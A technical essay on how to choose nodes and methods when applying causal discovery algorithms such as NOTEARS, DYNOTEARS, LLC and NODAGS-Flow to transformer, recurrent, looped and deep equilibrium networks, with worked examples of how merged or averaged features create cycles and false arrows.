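*A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, from Mechanistic Validity's documentation of a set of interpretability tools, proposes running NOTEARS on a transformer's attention heads and MLP layers. Most possible DAGs over these components contain arrows that the architecture rules out, such as one from layer 9 to layer 3, yet the document lists searching all of them as an advantage. Its sample command uses 40 prompts, which is very few for a model like GPT-2 small, with its 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Yin and colleagues instead use the order of computation, placing attention before the MLP block within each layer.

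A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output:

$$x^{(l+1)} = x^{(l)} + f_l\big(x^{(l)}\big)$$

A residual connection adds an arrow of weight 1 from $x^{(l)}$ to $x^{(l+1)}$, bypassing $f_l$. This arrow points forward like all the others, so it creates no cycle. It can look like a loop, especially in code, because programs often overwrite x with x + f(x), but $x^{(l)}$ and $x^{(l+1)}$ are separate variables computed at different times.

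What residual connections do change is the number of paths. After two layers,

$$x^{(2)} = x^{(0)} + f_0\big(x^{(0)}\big) + f_1\big(x^{(0)} + f_0(x^{(0)})\big).$$

If $f_0$ multiplies its input by 0.3 and $f_1$ by 0.2, raising $x^{(0)}$ by 1 raises $x^{(2)}$ by 1 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.06 = 1.56. The four terms correspond to the four paths through the two layers, and each further residual addition doubles the number of paths. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) write a transformer block as two residual additions, one for attention and one for the MLP. Twelve blocks therefore contain $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million.

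The number of arrows in the graph depends on the choice of nodes. If each node is the whole residual stream after one addition, the graph is a simple chain, because later layers receive information only through that stream. If the nodes are the input, the outputs of the 24 attention and MLP blocks, and the final result, each of the 26 nodes can feed every later one, so the graph has 325 arrows but still has no cycles.

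A method that allows arrows only between neighboring layers would miss many of these connections. In the agreement circuit of pythia-1b, for example, the head in layer 13 reads plural detectors from as far back as layer 1. Recording the layers in between would solve this problem, but it would also add copies of the same feature, and regression cannot reliably choose between them.

### Attention and generated text

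Attention moves information between tokens, so the graph needs a node for each token at each layer. In a model with causal attention, such as GPT-2, a token's node at layer l + 1 receives arrows from the layer l nodes of that token and earlier tokens. In a model with bidirectional attention, such as BERT, it also receives arrows from the layer l nodes of later tokens.

In "The key is", a bidirectional model can pass information from "key" to "is" and from "is" to "key". This mutual influence creates no cycle if the graph has a separate node for each token at each layer. One arrow runs from "key" at layer 1 to "is" at layer 2, and the other runs from "is" at layer 1 to "key" at layer 2. Every arrow goes up a layer, so no path returns to its starting node. A graph with only one node per token would contain a cycle. With causal attention, even that graph would have no cycle between different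 tokens, because every arrow between them would point to the later one.

Attention fits a linear structural equation model poorly for a different reason. In Blayney and colleagues' formula, the network computes the weight on each source token from the activations. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.9 in half the sentences and 0.1 in the other half. The matrix W has only one entry for this arrow, and a regression would set it near the average of 0.5, which is wrong for every sentence.

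When a language model generates text, each token it outputs becomes part of its input. For example, the last layer at position 7 determines the probabilities of the next token, the program picks a token, and that token becomes the input to the first layer at position 8. This adds an arrow from the last layer at one position to the first layer at the next. The graph still has no cycles, because every arrow leads either to a later position or to a higher layer at the same position.

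Forbidding arrows from later layers to earlier ones is correct for a fixed text. But if a researcher records the model while it generates text, a feature in layer 20 can influence a feature in layer 2 at a later position through the chosen token. The correct order is then by position first and layer second. If the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, generation also adds real noise, which activations otherwise lack.

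### Recurrent networks and time lags

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step and carries its state forward. Take two units that drive each other, with a weight of 0.8 from A to B and 0.5 from B to A:

$$A_t = 0.5\,B_{t-1} + u_t, \qquad B_t = 0.8\,A_{t-1} + v_t$$

Here u and v are the external inputs to the two units. If A receives a single pulse of size 1, B is at 0.8 after one step, A is at 0.4 after two, B is at 0.32 after three, and A is at 0.16 after four. The influence returns to A only at later time steps, so the path runs through five different nodes, $A_0$, $B_1$, $A_2$, $B_3$ and $A_4$.

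A graph like this, with a node for every variable at every step, is called an unrolled graph. Lohse and Wahl also define the summary graph, which has one node per variable and an arrow from one variable to another if the unrolled graph has one at any time lag. For the two units, the summary graph is the cycle A ⇄ B, whose h is about 0.16. NOTEARS would have to delete one of the two real arrows to bring h to zero.

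If the recordings keep the time steps apart, there is no need to delete anything. Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, extended NOTEARS to time series with the model

$$X = XW + YA + Z.$$

In DYNOTEARS, X holds the current values of the variables, Y holds their values at earlier steps, and Z is the noise. The matrix W contains the arrows within a time step, and the matrix A contains those from earlier steps. Arrows in A only go forward in time and cannot form a cycle, so DYNOTEARS requires only h(W) = 0. It minimizes squared error with separate L1 penalties on W and A, using the same augmented Lagrangian method as NOTEARS.

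The time-lagged arrows are also easier to identify. According to Pamfil and colleagues, the identifiability of A follows from standard results on time series, whereas identifying W requires either non-Gaussian noise or Gaussian noise with equal variances. In their simulations, DYNOTEARS reached F1 scores close to 1 with 500 samples on graphs of up to 100 variables. But they drew the weights within a time step from the same range that produces high varsortability in ordinary NOTEARS benchmarks. Lohse and Wahl replicated this kind of data and found that score-based methods did better when varsortability was higher, so the results for W are less convincing than those for the lagged arrows.

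Many artificial recurrent networks update all their units at once from the previous step. The within-step weights W are then zero, and the researcher can drop the acyclicity penalty. Regressing $A_t$ and $B_t$ on the previous values of both units recovers the weights of 0.5 and 0.8 if the outside inputs are independent noise or among the recorded variables.

The recordings have to include every step, however. Substituting one equation into the other gives

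$$A_t = 0.4\,A_{t-2} + 0.5\,v_{t-1} + u_t,$$

and B likewise depends on its own value two steps back with a weight of 0.4. A researcher who records every second step would therefore find two unrelated units that each drive themselves. Biologists and economists often can't avoid this, because their measurements are slower than the process. In a neural network, recording every step is only a question of storage.

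### Looped transformers

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth transformers, apply the same layers several times before predicting a token. Several language models from 2025 and 2026 work this way. According to *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026), Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers, whereas Huginn, Parcae and Looped-Qwen3 repeat only a block in the middle.

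Reusing weights does not create a cycle. Blayney and colleagues call each execution of a layer a virtual layer, so two layers that run eight times make 16 virtual layers. With a node for each feature in each virtual layer, the graph is acyclic, like that of a 16-layer transformer, but its connection weights repeat every two layers. A cycle appears only if the researcher merges the passes, which can also hide differences between them. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), a survey of these models, notes that shared modules can specialize in different roles depending on the state they receive.

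A residual connection inside a loop deserves special mention. On each pass it leads from one node to the next, but once the passes are merged it becomes an arrow from a variable to itself, with a weight of 1. This is the one setting in which a residual connection does create a cycle, and it affects whether the loop settles. Blayney and colleagues write one pass as

$$x_{t+1} = Mx_t + Ne + R(x_t, e),$$

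where e is the embedded text, M and N are matrices, and R is the nonlinear part. Without R, the state settles only if the spectral radius of M, its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, is below 1. A plain residual connection makes M the identity matrix, with a spectral radius of exactly 1. Feeding the text in again on every pass (input injection) can bring it below 1.

Blayney and colleagues ran four models on 256 math problems and compared the state after each pass with the state after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted into a looped model settled quickly, but Ouro, which has no input injection, kept drifting. The spectral radius was 0.48 in the converted Llama and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other converted models. Blayney and colleagues then trained small Parcae-style models that replaced M with a single number. When that number was 1.0, the residual stream kept growing,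 and predictions got worse when the model ran for more passes than in training. At 0.25, the model remained stable.

Settling depends on training as well as architecture. Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II*, trained Huginn-style models with five passes. When training sent gradients through all five, running the model for 64 passes raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by over 25%. When gradients went through only the last two passes, the increase was at most 2%. Tokens in the same text also settled after different numbers of passes, with little relation to their position. A researcher who records one particular pass may therefore record some tokens that have settled and others that are still changing.

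Some looped models save memory by keeping only the final pass of each earlier token for later tokens to attend to. The first pass of a new token then receives arrows from the last pass of earlier tokens. As with generated text, the graph is still acyclic, because every arrow points forward when the nodes are ordered by position first and by pass second.

A researcher can learn little from late passes about how a settled model reached its answer. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that once the state stops changing, any feature dictionary and any attribution graph built from it will stay the same from pass to pass, regardless of what happened earlier. The paper's 64 small looped transformers all perfectly solved problems like those in training, but their accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0 to 100%. All of them settled well before the last pass, so graphs of the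 late passes could not have explained the difference. Late recordings are also a problem for regression, because every value is a copy of the value from the previous pass.

### Models defined by their settled state

A deep equilibrium model makes the settled state its output. *Deep Equilibrium Models* (*Deep Equilibrium Models*, 2019) introduced the idea of replacing a stack of layers with one function f and defining the network's result as the state that f leaves unchanged:

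$$x^* = f(x^*, \text{input})$$

A program needs a solver to find this state. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) explains that the simplest solver starts at zero and applies f repeatedly until the state barely changes. If f has L layers, applying it K times is equivalent to one pass through K × L layers with repeated weights, according to *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026). The solver's steps are ordered, so their unrolled graph is acyclic.

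That graph describes the solver as much as the network, though. Suppose f consists of the two units from before, with constant inputs u = 1 and v = 0. Repeated application takes (A, B) from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 0.8), (1.4, 0.8) and (1.4, 1.12) toward (1.67, 1.33). Newton's method, which deep equilibrium models can also use, reaches that point in one step because the equations are linear. The two unrolled graphs are very different, but both runs end at values that satisfy A = 0.5B + u and B = 0.8A + v. For a deep equilibrium model, the cyclic graph A ⇄ B is therefore the better description of what the network computes.

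The difference also affects interventions. If a researcher overwrites A once and then lets the simple solver continue, the run still ends at (1.67, 1.33), as though A had no influence on B. If the researcher instead holds A at 2 throughout the run, B settles at 1.6, and dividing 1.6 by 2 gives the weight of 0.8.

### Learning a graph that has cycles

Data from settled states can mislead NOTEARS even about the arrow that it keeps. Let u and v vary independently from one input to the next, each with variance 1. The settled values are

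$$A = \frac{u + 0.5v}{0.6}, \qquad B = \frac{0.8u + v}{0.6},$$

with variances of 3.47 and 4.56 and a covariance of 3.61. Without the L1 penalty, NOTEARS draws the arrow from the variable with the lower variance, A → B, and gives it a weight of 3.61/3.47 = 1.04. The true weight is 0.8. The estimate is too high because it includes influence that ran from B to A, and the arrow B → A is missing altogether.

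Dropping the acyclicity penalty would not solve the problem. The covariance matrix of A and B has three distinct entries, but a cyclic model has four unknowns: the two weights and the variances of u and v. Many cyclic models therefore fit the same data equally well, so methods for cyclic graphs generally need interventions.

#### LLC

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer (2012), in *Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, developed a method called LLC for linear equations. In the notation used for W so far, the model and its settled state are

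$$x = W^T x + e, \qquad x = (I - W^T)^{-1} e.$$

The disturbances e stay constant while the system settles. The system settles to the same state from every starting point if all eigenvalues of W are below 1 in absolute value. For the two units, the eigenvalues are ±0.63, the square roots of 0.8 × 0.5.

In an experiment, the researcher sets some variables to random values and holds them there. This removes all arrows into those variables and leaves the other equations as they were:

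$$x = U W^T x + U e + c$$

U is a diagonal matrix with a 0 for each variable the researcher controls and a 1 for every other variable, and c holds the chosen values. Hyttinen and colleagues call a model asymptotically stable if it settles in every possible experiment. Mathematically, LLC requires only weak stability, which means that $I - UW^T$ is invertible in every experiment.

The weaker condition is useful when the graph omits components. In one example, $x_1$ influences $x_2$ directly with a weight of −0.7 and through $x_3$ with −0.8 × 0.8 = −0.64, while $x_2$ influences $x_1$ with a weight of 0.9. The full system settles, but if the graph leaves out $x_3$, the two weights from $x_1$ to $x_2$ add up to −1.34, and iterating the reduced equations would diverge. The reduced model is still weakly stable, and LLC can learn it.

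LLC works out direct weights from the total effects it measures. Suppose a third feature D drives A with an unknown weight w. Raising D by 1 raises A by 1.67 and B by 1.33, because the loop amplifies the change by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.4). The change in A must equal the direct effect plus whatever arrives through B:

$$1.67 = w + 0.5 \times 1.33$$

An experiment on B gives the 0.5, so w is 1. LLC sets up an equation like this for every pair of a controlled and an uncontrolled variable and solves the equations together.

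Hyttinen and colleagues proved exactly which experiments are sufficient to determine the weights. For every ordered pair of variables, at least one experiment must control the first but not the second. If any pair lacks such an experiment, different weights can produce the same covariances in all the experiments. Controlling each variable in its own experiment always satisfies the condition, but controlling several at once can reduce the number of experiments. For 64 features, eight experiments are enough if each feature is controlled in a different set of four. Each experiment would then overwrite around half of the features with random values, which could push a language model so far from its normal activations that linear equations no longer describe it.

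LLC requires experiments, but it doesn't need causal sufficiency or faithfulness. It allows correlated disturbances, so it can handle unrecorded common causes, which are hard to avoid in a network. But it can't detect arrows from a variable to itself. For example, if B keeps half of its value at each step and receives A with a weight of 0.4, it settles at the same value as it would with a weight of 0.8 and no memory.

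#### NODAGS-Flow

Sethuraman, Lopez and colleagues (2023), in *NODAGS-Flow*, allow nonlinear equations:

$$x = f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad x = U f(x) + U\varepsilon + c \ \text{ under intervention}$$

NODAGS-Flow requires f to be contractive, which guarantees a unique settled state in every experiment. A contractive f has a constant L below 1 such that, after f is applied to any two states, the distance between them is at most L times what it was. The two-unit loop meets this requirement with L = 0.8. With weights of 2 and 0.2, the loop would still settle because the product is again 0.4, but f would not be contractive because it could double the distance between two states. Rescaling A or B solves this, and NODAGS-Flow learns a scale for each variable during training.

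The method maximizes the likelihood of the data, which contains the term

$$\log|\det(I - J)| = -\sum_{k \ge 1} \frac{1}{k}\,\mathrm{tr}(J^k),$$

where J is the matrix of derivatives of f. As in NOTEARS, the traces add up closed walks. But NOTEARS forces its sum to zero, whereas NODAGS-Flow uses the sum to calculate how probable the data are under a graph with cycles. For the two units it is log 0.6, or about −0.51.

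Sethuraman and colleagues tested NODAGS-Flow on simulated graphs with 20 nodes, with 5,000 samples from an intervention on each node. It was the most accurate method on nonlinear graphs with cycles and did about as well as LLC on linear ones. On a ten-node linear problem, it needed about four interventions for nearly perfect recovery, considerably fewer than LLC. It probably needs fewer because it makes more assumptions, including that there are no hidden common causes. With purely observational data, it did worse than methods that enforce a DAG, which Sethuraman and colleagues attribute to the lack of identifiability. Their simulated noise had equal variances, an assumption that also inflated NOTEARS's measured accuracy.

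On measurements of 61 genes in melanoma cells, NODAGS-Flow predicted the results of unseen interventions better than LLC and the DAG methods did. The true gene network is unknown, so this result is stronger evidence for the model's predictions than for the individual arrows in its graph.

### Errors in strongly recurrent networks

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem for longer, because they often record the activity of neurons without being able to see the connections. In *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks* (2020), Abhranil Das and Ila Fiete tested how well connections can be inferred from activity in simulated circuits whose wiring they knew. According to Medical Xpress' *Study reveals that methods to infer the connectivity of neural circuits* (2020), the neurons formed a ring, and each had the same pattern of weights to the others,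 with a central peak and a dip on either side. A single parameter scaled all the weights, so the wiring pattern stayed the same while the circuit moved from weak to strong recurrence.

In strongly recurrent networks, a wide range of inference methods reported connections between highly correlated but unconnected neurons. *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (Fiete Lab, 2020) found that this bias remains regardless of the amount of data, even with recordings of every neuron, so hidden common causes can't explain it. Das and Fiete attribute the errors to a mismatch between the real dynamics and the model used for inference.

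A ring of four units shows how this can happen. Each unit drives its two neighbors with weight w and has no connection to the unit opposite. The units receive independent disturbances of equal variance, and the researcher records settled states and regresses each unit on the other three. With unlimited data, the results are:

| True weight between neighbors | Correlation of opposite units | Estimated weight between neighbors | Estimated weight between opposite units (true value 0) |
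|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.45 | 0.96 | 0.64 | −0.29 |

The false connection is negligible when the weights are weak, but when they are strong it is almost half as large as the estimate for the real connections. The error arises because the regression treats the other three units as fixed causes of the unit it predicts, although that unit also affects each of them.

Inferring connections can still be possible when recurrence is strong. *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons* fitted a model of spikes over time to a simulated random network of 1,000 neurons and misclassified less than 1% of the connections under ideal conditions. Real recordings fall short of those conditions because they miss many neurons. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that unobserved activity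 that is correlated over time causes worse errors in systems with stronger coupling.

Das and Fiete propose suppressing the circuit's activity with a simple input and recording it far from equilibrium. They suggest that with enough such data, even simple correlations could reveal the wiring better than sophisticated methods applied to equilibrium data. In the ring of four, a pulse to one unit reaches its neighbors after one step and the opposite unit only after two, so the first step distinguishes direct connections from indirect ones. For a recurrent or looped network, this is a good reason to record the early steps separately.

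Most architectures thus allow an acyclic graph if the nodes are fine enough, and the same architecture can call for different methods depending on that choice:

| Architecture | One node for each | Acyclic? | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network, with or without residual connections | unit or feature at each layer | yes | sparse regression in layer order |
| Transformer reading a fixed text, causal or bidirectional | feature at each token and layer | yes | sparse regression in layer order |
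| Bidirectional transformer | token, with layers merged | no | separate the layers |
| Transformer writing text | feature at each token and layer | yes | regression ordered by position, then layer |
| Recurrent network | unit at each time step | yes | regression on earlier steps, or DYNOTEARS if there are same-step arrows |
| Recurrent network | unit, with time steps merged | no, if there is feedback | LLC or NODAGS-Flow with interventions, if the network settles |
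| Looped transformer | feature at each token, pass and layer | yes | regression in computation order, including early passes |
| Looped transformer | feature, with passes merged | usually not | LLC or NODAGS-Flow with interventions, if the loop settles |
| Deep equilibrium model | unit at each solver step | yes | regression on earlier steps, which describes the solver |
| Deep equilibrium model | unit in the settled state | usually not | LLC or NODAGS-Flow, holding each intervention until the state settles |

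## How the choice of variables creates cycles and false edges

A transformer's graph has no cycles if each feature has a separate node at each token and layer, but that graph grows quickly. Following 64 features through 24 layers of a 20-token sentence takes 30,720 nodes. To shrink the graph, researchers may record a single layer, average over the tokens, or give each feature one node for the whole network. These shortcuts can produce arrows that correspond to nothing in the computation, and some of the shortcuts turn an acyclic computation into a cyclic graph.

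### Features from the same layer

Like two neurons in one MLP block, two SAE features at the same layer and token position cannot drive each other in a forward pass, but they can correlate strongly because they share inputs from earlier layers. Let X be some earlier quantity, such as the number of the subject, and let

$$A = X + e_1, \qquad B = X + e_2,$$

where X, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are independent with variance 1. A and B then have variance 2 and covariance 1, so regressing B on A gives a weight of 1/2 = 0.5. The true weight is zero, since overwriting A would leave B unchanged.

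NOTEARS would keep the false arrow between A and B, as it would for the two plural detectors and their unrecorded common cause. Here both directions fit equally well, so the arrow's direction depends on chance differences in the sample. Regressing B on both A and X would give A a weight of zero, but a graph restricted to one layer omits X, which belongs to an earlier layer.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, separate two kinds of dependence between features of a single layer:

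$$z_t = \sum_{\tau>0} B_\tau\, z_{t-\tau} + M z_t + \epsilon_t$$

Here $z_t$ contains the features at token t, the matrices $B_\tau$ contain influences from earlier tokens, and M contains relations within the same token. Song and colleagues describe the relations within a token as constraints, such as two features always occurring together or excluding each other. This description is sensible, but Song and colleagues also assume that M is acyclic, which forces a direction onto relations that may have none. For example, if the feature "this word is French" excludes the feature "this word is German", then the second also excludes the first.

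Arrows between tokens have a similar problem. Unless the model is generating the text, a layer-12 feature at one token can't influence a layer-12 feature at the next, because both depend only on lower layers.

Causal researchers use a better notation, a double-headed arrow (A ↔ B), for two variables that share a hidden cause.

### Dependence that comes from the SAE

SAEs limit how many features can be active at once, which can make features depend on each other even if the properties they represent are independent. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the k features with the largest values on each input. As *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a feature can be active only if it outranks nearly all the others.

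Suppose that two properties each occur in half of all inputs, independently of each other, and that the SAE has a feature for each but only one of the two can fire on any input. When both properties occur, the feature for the stronger one fires, and each is the stronger equally often. Each feature then fires on 3/8 of inputs, and they never fire together. The correlation between the features (counting each as on or off) is −0.6, although the properties are uncorrelated.

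Most pairs of features don't compete this directly. In a dictionary of 256 features that all fire equally often, fixing the number of places produces an average pairwise correlation of only about −0.004. The effect therefore matters mainly for features that often compete for the last few places.

Competition also affects which properties have a node. In an SAE for Evo1, a model of DNA sequences, over 70% of the features never fired because others always outranked them, even after the researchers subtracted the average activation. The features that did fire had 2.9 times the median variance of those that didn't. A property that varies little may therefore be missing from the dictionary and act as a hidden common cause.

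#### Absorption

Two features can also be negatively dependent when the properties they represent are positively dependent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) trained an SAE on artificial data in which a specific property occurred only together with a more general one. The SAE feature for the general property stopped firing whenever the specific property was present, and the specific feature represented both. The paper calls this absorption and proves that it lowers the SAE's training loss in this setting, so training for longer would not remove it.

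For example, suppose 20% of words start with S and 5% are the word "short". The two properties have a correlation of 0.46. With complete absorption, the "starts with S" feature fires only on the 15% of words that start with S but aren't "short", and its correlation with the "short" feature is −0.10. A graph learned from these features would have a weak negative arrow between them, or none, even though the properties are clearly positively correlated.

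*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) offers the theoretical explanation that SAE training favors features that exclude each other, and that absorption turns a hierarchy into such features. But in practice, according to *SAEBench* (2025), a "starts with S" feature might miss an arbitrary 5% of the words it should respond to, and an absorbed feature often still fires weakly.

#### Mixed features

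Limiting an SAE to too few features at a time can also make its features mix properties. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested this on artificial data with five properties, one of which correlated with each of the other four. When the SAE could use as many features at a time as the data required, it recovered all five properties exactly. With a lower limit, the features for those four properties each included part of the fifth, with the same sign as the correlation.

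*Sparse but Wrong* gives the example of a "French poetry" feature that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter". Strengthening this feature would also weaken the model's representation of Harry Potter. Even an intervention could therefore produce a false arrow from French poetry to something that only Harry Potter influences.

Some training methods deliberately change the correlations between features. *Causal Concept Graphs* takes all its nodes from layer 12 and trains its SAE with a penalty on covariance between features. Its graph learner later relies on that covariance.

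### Averaging over tokens

Sentences differ in length, so a regression across sentences needs a way to line up their tokens. The simplest is to average each activation over the sentence, as Yin and colleagues do for neurons. If the layers stay separate, the arrows still run from earlier to later layers and can't form a cycle, but the average doesn't record which token influenced which.

Subject-verb agreement depends on whether the subject is plural, and averaging a detector's activations over a phrase can hide this. "The keys to the cabinet" needs "are", while "The key to the cabinets" needs "is". Each phrase has five words, one of them a plural noun, so a detector that responds equally to all plural nouns has the same average on both. In a dataset of such phrases, a regression on the averages would find no link between the detector and the verb, even if the detector's activation at the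 subject completely controlled the verb.

In other cases the arrow exists, but its strength has no single value. Let $A_1$ and $A_2$ be feature A at the first and second token, and let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be feature B one layer later. With causal attention, the first token can influence both, and the second only itself:

$$B_1 = 0.5\,A_1, \qquad B_2 = 0.5\,A_1 + 0.5\,A_2$$

Setting the average of A to 1 has a different effect on B depending on how the researcher does it:

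| A at tokens 1 and 2 | B at tokens 1 and 2 | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.5, 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) call a coarse model consistent with a fine one if both predict the same effects of interventions. For linear equations, they proved that a model of such averages is consistent with the original if every source variable has the same total influence on the targets. The example doesn't meet this condition, because $A_1$ has a total influence of 1 and $A_2$ has 0.5. Causal attention makes unequal influence likely, because early tokens have more later tokens to influence.

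The same mistake caused confusion in medicine, where studies disagreed about whether raising total cholesterol increased or reduced heart disease. Rubenstein and colleagues explain that total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective, and that different diets had raised different parts of the sum. Raising total cholesterol can therefore mean different interventions with different effects, and so can raising the average of A.

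Averaging can also produce cycles if the model writes the text itself, because A can influence B through one chosen token and B can influence A through the next.

### One node for a feature in all layers

Many features persist through a transformer. *fmxcoders* (2026) reports that SAEs trained separately on each layer find features with nearly identical directions in many consecutive layers. Treating these as one feature solves a problem for regression, which can't distinguish between near-identical copies.

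But merging layers can also create cycles. Suppose that two features persist from layer 1 to layer 2, and each also contributes to the other:

$$A_2 = A_1 + 0.5\,B_1, \qquad B_2 = B_1 + 0.8\,A_1$$

The graph is acyclic with four nodes, one for each feature in each layer, and regressing the layer-2 values on the layer-1 values recovers every weight. Using one node per feature creates the cycle A ⇄ B. If $A_1$ and $B_1$ are independent with variance 1, A's average over the two layers has variance 1.06, B's has variance 1.16, and their covariance is 0.65. Given these averages, NOTEARS without the L1 penalty would omit B → A and return A → B with a weight of 0.61, which matches neither real weight.

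Merging a feature's appearances in different layers into one variable can mislead even when it creates no cycle. If feature A in layer 5 influences B in layer 8, and B in layer 2 influences C in layer 4, the merged graph is the chain A → B → C. This chain suggests that A influences C, which is impossible because the model computes C before A. The acyclicity penalty is zero for this chain, so it doesn't detect the error.

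Grouping features by hand can also create cycles. In an attribution graph, a feature $P_3$ in layer 3 might influence $Q_6$ in layer 6, which influences $P_9$ in layer 9. If a researcher combines $P_3$ and $P_9$ into one node, $P$, because they have similar meanings, the path becomes the cycle $P ⇄ Q_6$.

#### Dictionaries that span layers

A crosscoder is an SAE trained with one dictionary for several layers, and each feature can read from and write to all of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how this removes duplicate features and lets a feature skip layers that leave it unchanged, which makes circuits much simpler.

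The survey distinguishes causal crosscoders, which read only from the current layer and earlier ones, from acausal crosscoders, which read from any layer. The value of an acausal crosscoder's feature can depend on the last layer, so an arrow from that feature to something in the middle of the network can have a "cause" that the model finishes computing after the effect.

How many layers a feature spans also depends on the training method. The method in *fmxcoders* puts single-layer features at a disadvantage, so training favors features that span several layers.

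Cross-layer transcoders, which Ameisen and colleagues use for their attribution graphs, avoid this problem. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) describes each feature as reading the residual stream at one layer and contributing to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A persistent feature needs only one node, because it can influence distant layers directly. The node still has a definite place in the computation order, so the arrows can't form a cycle unless someone groups the nodes afterwards.

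### When a coarse graph is still causal

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, developed a general theory of coarse and fine models for interpretability. Let τ be the rule that turns fine values into coarse ones, and let ω turn an intervention i on the fine model M into one on the coarse model M*. The coarse model is consistent if

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M^*_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

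for every intervention that ω covers. In other words, intervening on the network and then summarizing the result must give the same answer as intervening on the summary.

The averages over layers fail this test. The average of A is 1 whether we set $A_1$ to 2 and $A_2$ to 0 or set $A_1$ to 0 and $A_2$ to 2, but the average of B is 0.8 higher in the first case.

The theory allows cycles. Geiger and colleagues remark that merging variables generally creates them, even when the fine model has none. Their example is bubble sort, an algorithm that goes through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. With one variable for each list position on each pass, the graph is acyclic. If each position's variables are merged into one that holds its whole history, every position influences every other, because the histories must fit together into one valid run. Giving a feature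 one node across all layers is a very similar merge.

#### Cluster graphs

A cluster graph requires less than a full coarse model. Its nodes are groups of variables, with an arrow from group V to group W if at least one member of V has an arrow to at least one member of W. Ferreira and Assaad (2025) explain in *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in a C-DMG over ADMGs* that the cycle V ⇄ W means that some member of V influences some member of W and that some member of W influences some member of V, but these can be four different variables.

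Earlier theory ruled out groupings that produce cycles. Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) removed this restriction in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*. They showed that a cluster graph can represent an acyclic system as long as no cycle consists entirely of single-variable groups. The cycle between P and Q meets this condition because P has two members.

Both papers also extend the do-calculus, a set of rules for deriving the effects of interventions from a causal graph and passive data. Ferreira and Assaad's version requires either that the group sizes are unknown or that no single-variable group is in a cycle with another group. Q has only one member, so a researcher who knows the groups can't rely on that result, but Yvernes and colleagues' rules account for group sizes and still apply. *Identifying Macro Causal Effects in C-DMGs over DMGs* (2025) also covers fine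 graphs that themselves contain cycles.

These results have limited use for network features. They assume that the researcher already has the correct cluster graph, so they don't help to learn one. They also assume that every combination of values has a positive probability, which exact copies violate, although Ferreira and Assaad note that this assumption can be relaxed. Finally, the effects they derive are those of intervening on whole groups, which *From Local to Cluster* (2026) describes as setting all of a group's members at once. If one node represents a feature across 24 layers, intervening on it would mean overwriting the feature in all 24.

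#### Cycles that describe a settled state

A cycle can have a stronger meaning if the system settles. Rubenstein and colleagues proved that when a linear system repeats the same step with constant inputs, its settled state has a consistent model, which may be cyclic. The result requires the step to be contractive, as in NODAGS-Flow, and interventions to hold a variable fixed at every step.

A looped transformer may roughly satisfy these conditions. An ordinary transformer doesn't, because each layer has different weights and the computation stops after the last one. Its merged graph is still a valid cluster graph, but the cycle doesn't describe a state the model settles into.

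### The case for coarse variables

Geiger and colleagues point out that in one sense we already know every low-level causal fact about a neural network, but that these facts don't help people understand it. A graph with 30,000 nodes has the same drawback. Physicists avoid this by using coarse variables such as temperature and pressure instead of the motions of individual molecules.

Coarse variables can also describe a network exactly. Geiger and colleagues built a 34-neuron network that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or different in both. An algorithm with seven variables describes the network, and the two respond identically to every intervention in the test set. Each of the algorithm's two intermediate variables stands for four neurons in the same layer, so merging those neurons creates no cycle. However,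 the researchers set the network's weights by hand to make this work, and a trained network is unlikely to match an algorithm so exactly.

A researcher may also want a summary of many inputs. Yin and colleagues learn one circuit per task and describe these circuits as complementary to attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time. A cluster graph can show whether plural features generally influence verb features without a node for every token of every sentence, as long as readers don't treat a path through several groups as a chain of causes.

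### Rules for choosing nodes

An arrow can represent a mechanism only if its two ends are specific enough for the network to connect them. Some practical rules follow:

1. Give each node a layer and a token position, and in a looped model also a pass. If sentences differ in length, choose positions by their role, such as "subject" and "last word before the verb", which is how Yao and colleagues traced agreement in pythia-1b.
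2. Allow an arrow only if the architecture has a route from its tail to its head. Connect features at the same layer and token with a double-headed arrow or leave them unconnected.
3. Include features from earlier layers, even if only the later ones are of interest, so that the regression can account for shared inputs.
4. Learn the fine graph first and merge nodes afterwards. A fine graph has exactly one cluster graph for a given grouping, but as Ferreira and Assaad note, many fine graphs can share the same cluster graph.
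5. Before replacing a group with its average, set the group to the same average in several different ways. If later activations respond differently, split the group.
6. For features that persist across layers, use a dictionary in which each feature reads from a single layer.
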